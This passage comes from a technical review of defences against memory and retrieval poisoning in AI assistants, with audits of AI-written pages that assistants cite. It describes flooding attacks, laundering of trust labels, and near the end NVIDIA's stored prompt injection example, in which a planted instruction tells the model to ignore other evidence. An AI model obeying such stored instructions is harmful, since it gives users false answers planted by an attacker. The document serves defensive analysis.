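If the firm gives web pages a provenance score of 0.3, the claim about the fire test counts for at most 0.3, however confidently it is worded. When attackers flooded the memory with repeated false statements, this rule kept their success rate at zero, compared with 100 percent for simple baselines.

Reliability scores also helped without an attack. On a test set of contradictory and outdated statements, the memory that used them scored 100, compared with 90 for a language model reading the raw notes and 67 for a memory that always treated the latest statement as true. On part of a standard set of ordinary conversations, updating probabilities did no better than treating the latest statement as true, because people rarely contradicted themselves there.

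The cap is vulnerable to laundering. If the firm scores the assistant's own writing at 0.8, the same claim can enter memory through the March report with a score of up to 0.8. Singh states that the rule needs taint tracking to prevent this, but does not implement it.

Aegis uses provenance differently, adding a trust bonus to each memory's search score. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score is

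score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust

where trust is 0 for untrusted memories and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. An untrusted memory outranks a trusted one if its advantage in similarity is larger than 0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ. Under Aegis's default weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, that limit is 0.175. The false memories had an advantage of about 0.32, so the label made no detectable difference. Accuracy was 31.7 percent with it and 30 percent without.

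*Utility Under Attack* then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, which moved the limit to 0.544. Accuracy under attack rose to 47.5 percent. Two further tests showed why this helped:

| Store | Accuracy without the label | Accuracy with the stronger label |
|---|---|---|
| False memories, plus many harmless untrusted ones that no question needs | 31.7% | 70.0% |
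| No false memories, but the right answers come from untrusted sources | 85.8% | 4.2% |

In effect, the stronger label excluded all untrusted text, which helps when nobody needs that text. In the second store, though, no memory containing the right answer reached the search results for any of the 120 questions. The model usually said it didn't know, which is better than a false answer but doesn't help the person asking.

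*Utility Under Attack* concludes that a bonus added to similarity has no usable setting. It tested only two settings, and its claim about the settings between them rests on the arithmetic and on one embedding model. It proposed a quota instead, in which untrusted text may fill at most a fixed number of places in the search results, but did not build one. With a quota of one place in five, the building firm's search could still return the March report, but the other four results might contradict it. If the store held nothing else about that adhesive, the report would still be the only evidence.

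*ElephantBroker* ranks facts by verification, giving each fact more weight as supporting evidence builds up. Its published validation consists of more than 2,200 software tests, which check that the parts work as designed.

### Labels that expire

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, limit how long a search can return a document that nobody has checked. A new document becomes searchable at once, with a provisional label and a deadline. If it passes verification in time, it becomes trusted. If the deadline comes first, a separate timer hides it until verification finishes. The timer doesn't wait in the verifier's queue, so a backlog can't extend the period. The guarantee is

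unchecked exposure ≤ time allowed + time needed to hide the document

The main test used a store of 600 newsgroup posts with planted passages added, a one-second limit, and a deliberately slowed verifier. The table gives the median, over five runs, of the number of times a search returned a planted passage.

| Policy | Planted passages returned | When harmless documents first appeared |
|---|---|---|
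| No checking | 49 | At once |
| Search first, check later, no deadline | 34 | At once |
| Search first, with a one-second deadline | 7 | At once, then hidden for a time |
| Check first | 0 | After 6.3 seconds |

The deadline also hid every harmless new document before the slow verifier reached it, typically for about five seconds. When the verifier kept up, the deadline made no difference.

These figures assume a verifier that makes no mistakes. Xu and colleagues built a real detector, tuned to one method of writing planted text. It caught 125 of 128 passages written with that method, but only 4 of 64 passages with a natural-looking ending it had not been tuned on, and it wrongly rejected 65 of 320 harmless documents. A deadline gives no protection once the verifier has approved a false document.

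The design suits a news service, where a delay of six seconds may matter. At the building firm, an engineer does the check by obtaining a test certificate, which may take two days. If the March report were searchable in the meantime, 40 answers about adhesives could draw on it. The firm loses little by checking first, because few staff need a report in the index on the day the assistant writes it.

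Labels also help with cleanup after an alert. Xu and colleagues compared three removal methods, all of which removed every planted passage. Removing everything from the same source also took out about 83 percent of the harmless documents. Removing the same batch took out about 43 percent, and following exact derivation records took out none.

### The firewall as the limiting case

The designs that act on retrieval and the output firewall differ in degree. Let *g*(*x*) be 1 if a model wrote document *x* and 0 otherwise, and let the search rank documents by

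score(*x*) = similarity(*q*, *x*) − *λ* × *g*(*x*)

Auto-ingestion corresponds to *λ* = 0, where a generated report is ranked on the same terms as an original document. A moderate *λ* gives the kind of label that Aegis uses. Once *λ* exceeds the largest possible difference in similarity, a generated report appears only if the store has too few original documents to fill the results. An output firewall excludes generated text even then. A quota of zero places or a deadline of zero seconds has the same effect.

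The label is also much simpler at this extreme. A moderate label must record which sources influenced a report and how far to trust each one, and laundering can corrupt that information. A firewall depends only on whether a model wrote the text. A summary of a summary is still generated text, so paraphrasing can't improve its status. The report's folder serves as its label, so no model has to estimate it.

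| Design | What has to hold | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures and a vote | Every write passes through the signing server, and false entries are few | Some accuracy, and ten model calls per question |
| Derivation links that block actions | The links stay strong through every rewriting | Some harmless actions, and any protection of answers |
| Origin labels that block actions | Channels get correct labels, and derived text inherits them | Automatic actions based on a single outside source, and any protection of answers |
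| Provenance cap or trust bonus | Labels are correct, and the weights suit the store | Useful facts that arrive from untrusted sources |
| Deadline for unchecked documents | The verifier rarely approves false text | Continuous access to new documents during a backlog |
| Output firewall | No automatic route leads from outputs to the index or back to the model | Search over reports until a person promotes them |

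The firewall's condition is not easy to meet, as the routes through startup files and shared drives showed, but the label designs need an equivalent condition. Sharma warns that any write path around the signing server is a bypass. Copying text by hand defeats both approaches, because the copy has no label and is outside the original folder.

Labels are the better choice when an agent has to reuse its own notes, as a long-running coding agent does. An action gate then limits the harm without erasing the agent's memory. The building firm could use both separation and labels by keeping its reports outside the index, attaching origin records to them, and requiring the purchasing agent to pass an action gate.

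### Detectors of AI-written text

A firm that never labelled its documents might use a detector of AI-written text to find old AI-written reports in its store, but none of the defences above tests this. The closest experiment is the filter in Chen and colleagues' simulation, which lowered accuracy on one question set, probably because it also removed valid documents.

Such a detector also estimates only whether a model wrote a text, but the firm needs to know whether its own assistant wrote it and from which sources. A supplier may well use a model to polish an accurate data sheet, which a filter would then discard. The filter could also miss the planted page and a wiki entry in which an engineer retells the March report in her own words, since a person could have written both.

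The narrower form of Sharma's theorem also applies to a detector that filters on content alone when it faces an attacker. The detector's users can't rule out a false passage that looks human-written. The detector in *Bounded Provisional Visibility* looked for planted text, not AI-written text, but its failure on an unfamiliar ending shows how easily a content test can fail when the writing changes.

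When recycling is accidental, a detector's errors matter more than deliberate evasion. Suppose 100 old reports are scattered among 1,000 other documents, and a detector catches 90 percent of the reports and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. If the firm deleted everything flagged, it would lose 50 legitimate documents and still miss ten reports. It would do better to have someone check the 140 flagged documents first. If the firm still has the assistant's logs or saved files, the search for copied text described earlier is more reliable than guessing from style.

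## Cases and measurements from deployed systems

Several groups have run AI-text detectors on the web pages that commercial assistants cite. Their counts give a rough idea of how much AI-written text already reaches models through web search, which is how the building firm's assistant found the planted page.

### AI-written pages among the sources

Druck and Smith started their simulations from pages that ChatGPT had cited in January 2026 for about 1,000 questions. GPTZero classified 38.9 percent of those pages as AI-written. When they collected ChatGPT's citations again in early June, the share was 42.7 percent. It rose from 41.1 to 45.8 percent for questions comparing named things, such as products or restaurants, and from 20.6 to 27.5 percent for open-ended questions. The confidence intervals for the overall figures are about one point either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase,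 but the intervals don't account for GPTZero's errors.

An academic audit, *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), found much less AI-written text in ChatGPT's sources. The researchers put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their ordinary web interfaces. The four assistants cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract the text of 19,154, and the detector Pangram classified 16 percent of these as AI-written.

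The reported shares for the individual assistants are probably too low, because the denominators seem to include pages whose text could not be extracted. For ChatGPT, the reported figure is 765 AI-written pages, or 7.3 percent of everything it cited. If ChatGPT's pages were readable at the average rate, about 10 percent of its readable pages would be AI-written.

Graphite, the firm where Druck and Smith work, had reported a lower share for ChatGPT in 2025. Its *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* gives 18 percent for both ChatGPT and Perplexity, counting only articles and list pages.

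Two companies in the search business have measured how often Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results, cite AI-generated pages. The detector company Originality.ai checked the citations for 29,000 searches on health, finance, law and politics, and reports the result in *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated*. Another 15.2 percent of the cited documents were unclassifiable, mostly because they had too little text or the link was broken. Ahrefs' *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing* reports that 87.8 percent of cited pages were "at least AI-assisted", a much wider category that includes pages people wrote with some help from a model.

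| Source | Assistant | Share of cited pages | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite, 2025 | ChatGPT, Perplexity | 18% each | Articles and lists with mostly AI text |
| Druck and Smith, January 2026 | ChatGPT | 38.9% | "AI" or "Mixed" |
| Druck and Smith, June 2026 | ChatGPT | 42.7% | "AI" or "Mixed" |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Copilot | 27.8% | "Likely" or "Highly Likely AI" |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Gemini | 14.7% | Same |
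| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Perplexity | 9.4% | Same |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | ChatGPT | 7.3% | Same |
| Originality.ai | Google AI Overviews | 10.4% | Classified as AI-generated |
| Ahrefs | Google AI Overviews | 87.8% | Any AI assistance |

The type of question probably explains much of the gap between the figures for ChatGPT. In Druck and Smith's January data, the share was twice as high for comparisons as for open-ended questions, and comparisons made up most of their set. Companies have a reason to mass-produce comparison pages, and Allaham and Diakopoulos mention brands that publish AI-written "best X" lists that rank themselves first. Questions about vaccines or sea levels lead more often to government sites and journals.

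The counting rules matter less. Druck and Smith counted pages that GPTZero labelled "Mixed", while Allaham and Diakopoulos excluded the 1.4 percent of pages that Pangram labelled "Possibly AI". Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* used a separate sample of 55,400 web articles, of which GPTZero labelled 6.4 percent "Mixed". The rules could therefore account for several percentage points, but not for thirty.

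### Correcting for the detector

Let *p* be the true share of AI-written pages, *m* the share of those that the detector misses, and *f* the share of human pages that it wrongly flags. The detector then reports

observed = *p* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (observed − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

In the published tests, *f* is consistently small. Graphite ran three detectors on 15,700 articles published before ChatGPT was released, and the detectors wrongly flagged 1.4 to 1.8 percent of them as AI-generated.

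Estimates of *m* differ between tests. When Graphite had three recent models write articles from short summaries, GPTZero missed 0.07 percent of them on average and Pangram 1.4 percent. Allaham and Diakopoulos also got perfect scores from both detectors on 200 texts they had generated. They then tested 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had reported as publishing AI-written news. Pangram missed 31 percent of these and GPTZero 30 percent. These rates assume that a model wrote every article, which nobody could confirm, so the true rates may be lower.

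Correcting for GPTZero's error rates in Graphite's tests changes Druck and Smith's June figure only from 42.7 to 42 percent. If GPTZero missed 30 percent of AI-written pages on the open web, the true share would be about 60 percent. Correcting for Pangram's higher miss rate and its false positive rate in the same tests would raise Allaham and Diakopoulos's figure from 16 to about 21 percent. They present their figure as a lower bound for this reason.

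Neither group tested AI drafts that a person had edited. Many of the building firm's reports would be edited drafts if colleagues tidied them before sharing, so a detector's published accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would find these reports.

Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the pages that Pangram had classified as AI-written and found no disclosure of AI use on any of them. A retrieval system that relied on publishers to label generated text would have treated all 200 as human writing.

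Blocking specific websites would not work much better. The AI-written pages came from 1,754 sites, two thirds of which had only one such page. The 35 sites with the most AI-written pages accounted for only a quarter of the total, and they included Reddit and a government archive of medical papers, which few developers would want to block.

### Whose text comes back

These audits can't show that a system is retrieving its own answers, because detectors can't identify which model wrote a page or distinguish a page that repeats an answer from one that reports someone's original research. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they could not identify the self-authored pages in their data, and that they have not proved that collapse is already happening outside their simulations.

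The self-authored share could be small and still matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ChatGPT wrote half of the AI-written pages it cites, and that one in ten of those repeats its earlier answer to a similar question. The self-authored share would be

0.427 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.021

or about 2 percent. If an answer cites ten pages and the self-authored ones are scattered at random, about one answer in five would cite at least one of them. In the simulations, a single self-authored article was enough to make many answers identical.

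The company that runs an assistant has logs of what its model wrote, so it could measure this share directly by comparing each cited page with the model's earlier answers to similar questions. Druck and Smith suggest a similar comparison but expect it to be harder than ordinary AI detection.

Ahrefs found that Google's AI-generated summaries cite other AI-generated content, and calls this a feedback loop. It is a loop only if the cited pages also draw on the summaries, which Ahrefs' figures don't establish.

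Whether assistants prefer AI-written pages is also unsettled. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's AI Overviews cited AI-written documents more often than human-written ones, even when both ranked equally high in the search results. Most of the difference came from citations that were not among the search results. Originality.ai likewise found that 12.8 percent of citations from outside the top 100 results were AI-written, compared with 7.7 percent of those from inside it. Both studies drew the same kind of searches from the same public dataset, so they do not independently confirm each other.

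Two other results suggest no preference for AI-written pages. In simulations, Druck and Smith found that an AI-written page by someone else had no advantage once they controlled for quality. Ahrefs found practically no correlation (0.017) between how much of a page was AI-written and how early an AI Overview cited it. However, this measures the order of citations, not the chance of being cited.

Graphite estimates that the AI-written share of new English-language articles held at about half in each of the five quarters to early 2026. Even at that constant rate, the AI-written share of the accumulated web keeps rising, because it began near zero. The AI-written share of assistants' citations could therefore rise for years without any change in how assistants choose sources.

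### Grokipedia

The best-documented case of AI assistants citing a model-written reference work involves Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. According to Storyboard18, xAI's chatbot Grok writes and edits the articles without transparent human review.

Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* describes tests by the Guardian in which ChatGPT used Grokipedia as a source on specific, contested subjects, including the Iranian government's ties to a telecommunications company and the British historian Richard Evans. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*, quoting The Verge, reports that Gemini, Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews, Perplexity and Microsoft also use it, though it remained a minor source overall. According to the title of Ahrefs' *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*,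 Wikipedia has 70 times as many citations as Grokipedia and five times as many pages.

Much of Grokipedia was not originally written by Grok. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56 percent of the Grokipedia articles it collected carried Wikipedia's licence, and that these were on average 90 percent similar to their Wikipedia counterparts. The rest averaged 77 percent. An assistant that cites an article adapted from Wikipedia may be passing on text that Wikipedia's volunteers wrote. If it also cites Wikipedia, the reader sees two sources that agree because one copied the other.

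Grok can also add errors of its own. In January 2026, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, Grok suggested an edit to Musk's entry saying that the files on the financier Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk. A batch released the day before had mentioned him several times. If the site had published that sentence, any assistant that searched the web could have retrieved it as an encyclopedia's statement.

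When Grok writes or edits an article, the text goes onto a public website and into search engine indexes. An assistant can then retrieve the text through a web search and cite the page, even if the assistant's maker has no connection to xAI.

Citations of Grokipedia fell in early 2026, apparently because of a change at Google. Peec AI, which tracks how often assistants mention websites, reports that Grokipedia lost visibility in Google's results in late January and early February. ChatGPT, AI Mode and AI Overviews cited it less at the same time. Peec AI attributes this to all three relying on Google's rankings, ChatGPT because it uses Google Search extensively. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* describes the same rise and fall and reports that the decline seemed to continue with Google's March update.

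The timing supports Peec AI's explanation but doesn't prove it, since OpenAI or Google could have adjusted their assistants in the same weeks. A lower ranking is also a weak fix, because the false sentences stay on the site and can reappear in answers if the ranking recovers or if someone asks a question that few other pages answer. According to Storyboard18, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of public sources and applies safety measures.

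To prevent this, OpenAI would have had to screen what its search tool admits, because the text came from another company's model and a firewall on OpenAI's own outputs would not have caught it. Peec AI says that Grok also uses Google Search, so Grok could retrieve an article that it wrote itself. xAI could block this by excluding its own encyclopedia from Grok's searches, as the building firm would do with its published reports. The reports of citations cover ChatGPT, Google's products, Perplexity and Microsoft, so they don't show whether Grok retrieves the site.

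Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit contains a smaller example of the same kind. Factually was among the sites with the most AI-written pages. It calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and warns on its home page that accuracy is hard. The four assistants cited 28 Factually pages that Pangram classified as AI-written. If a program wrote those pages in answer to people's questions, the assistants were using another program's answers as evidence.

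Readers are unlikely to catch errors that arrive this way. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a study by Chapekis and Lieb in which people who visited pages with an AI summary clicked a link inside the summary in only 1 percent of visits.

### Advice to developers

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* covers deliberately planted text. In its example, an application answers questions about people's favourite books. An attacker uses the form for book titles to enter an instruction telling the model to ignore all other evidence and name *The Divine Comedy* as everyone's favourite, and the application stores it. When another user asks what Sonia Young likes to read, the search returns both her real preference and the instruction, and the model gives the attacker's answer. NVIDIA made up this example, so it is not evidence that such attacks have succeeded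 against real products.

The text here enters through a form that is working as intended. NVIDIA warns that an attacker could also leave instructions in wikis and code repositories that developers are likely to scrape into their retrieval stores. An output firewall would not stop either route, because a person wrote the text, not a model.

NVIDIA recommends that developers limit who can add information to the retrieval store and in what form. It suggests restricting the length of entries, converting them to fixed formats, and flagging those with unusual embeddings for human review. It also advises developers to consider everyone who has ever had write access to a source, since those people can in effect send text to the model.

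The advice has no rule for text written by the application's own model, even though NVIDIA mentions "past interactions" as one way a fact might get into the store. A developer could extend the advice by treating the model as another contributor. Under the principle of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access it needs, the model would then get the read-only search account that an output firewall uses.

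The other measures would do little about the March report. A length limit works for book titles but not for reports, which are usually long. The report's embedding would not look unusual either, because it would be similar to the embeddings of the firm's other documents about adhesives.

### Measuring a firm's own store

All the detector audits examine public web pages that public assistants cited, so a firm can't infer from them how much of its own store is machine-written. The share could be near zero in an archive of signed test certificates and very high in a wiki where staff paste in their assistant's answers.

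Unlike outside auditors, the firm can check a document against its assistant's saved reports and logs. An engineer could draw 400 documents at random from the store, search the logs for matching passages, and ask the people who filed the doubtful ones where the text came from. The firm could then estimate how much of the store came from its own assistant, with a margin of error of at most about five percentage points. It would also learn how each of those documents got in and whether that route is still open.
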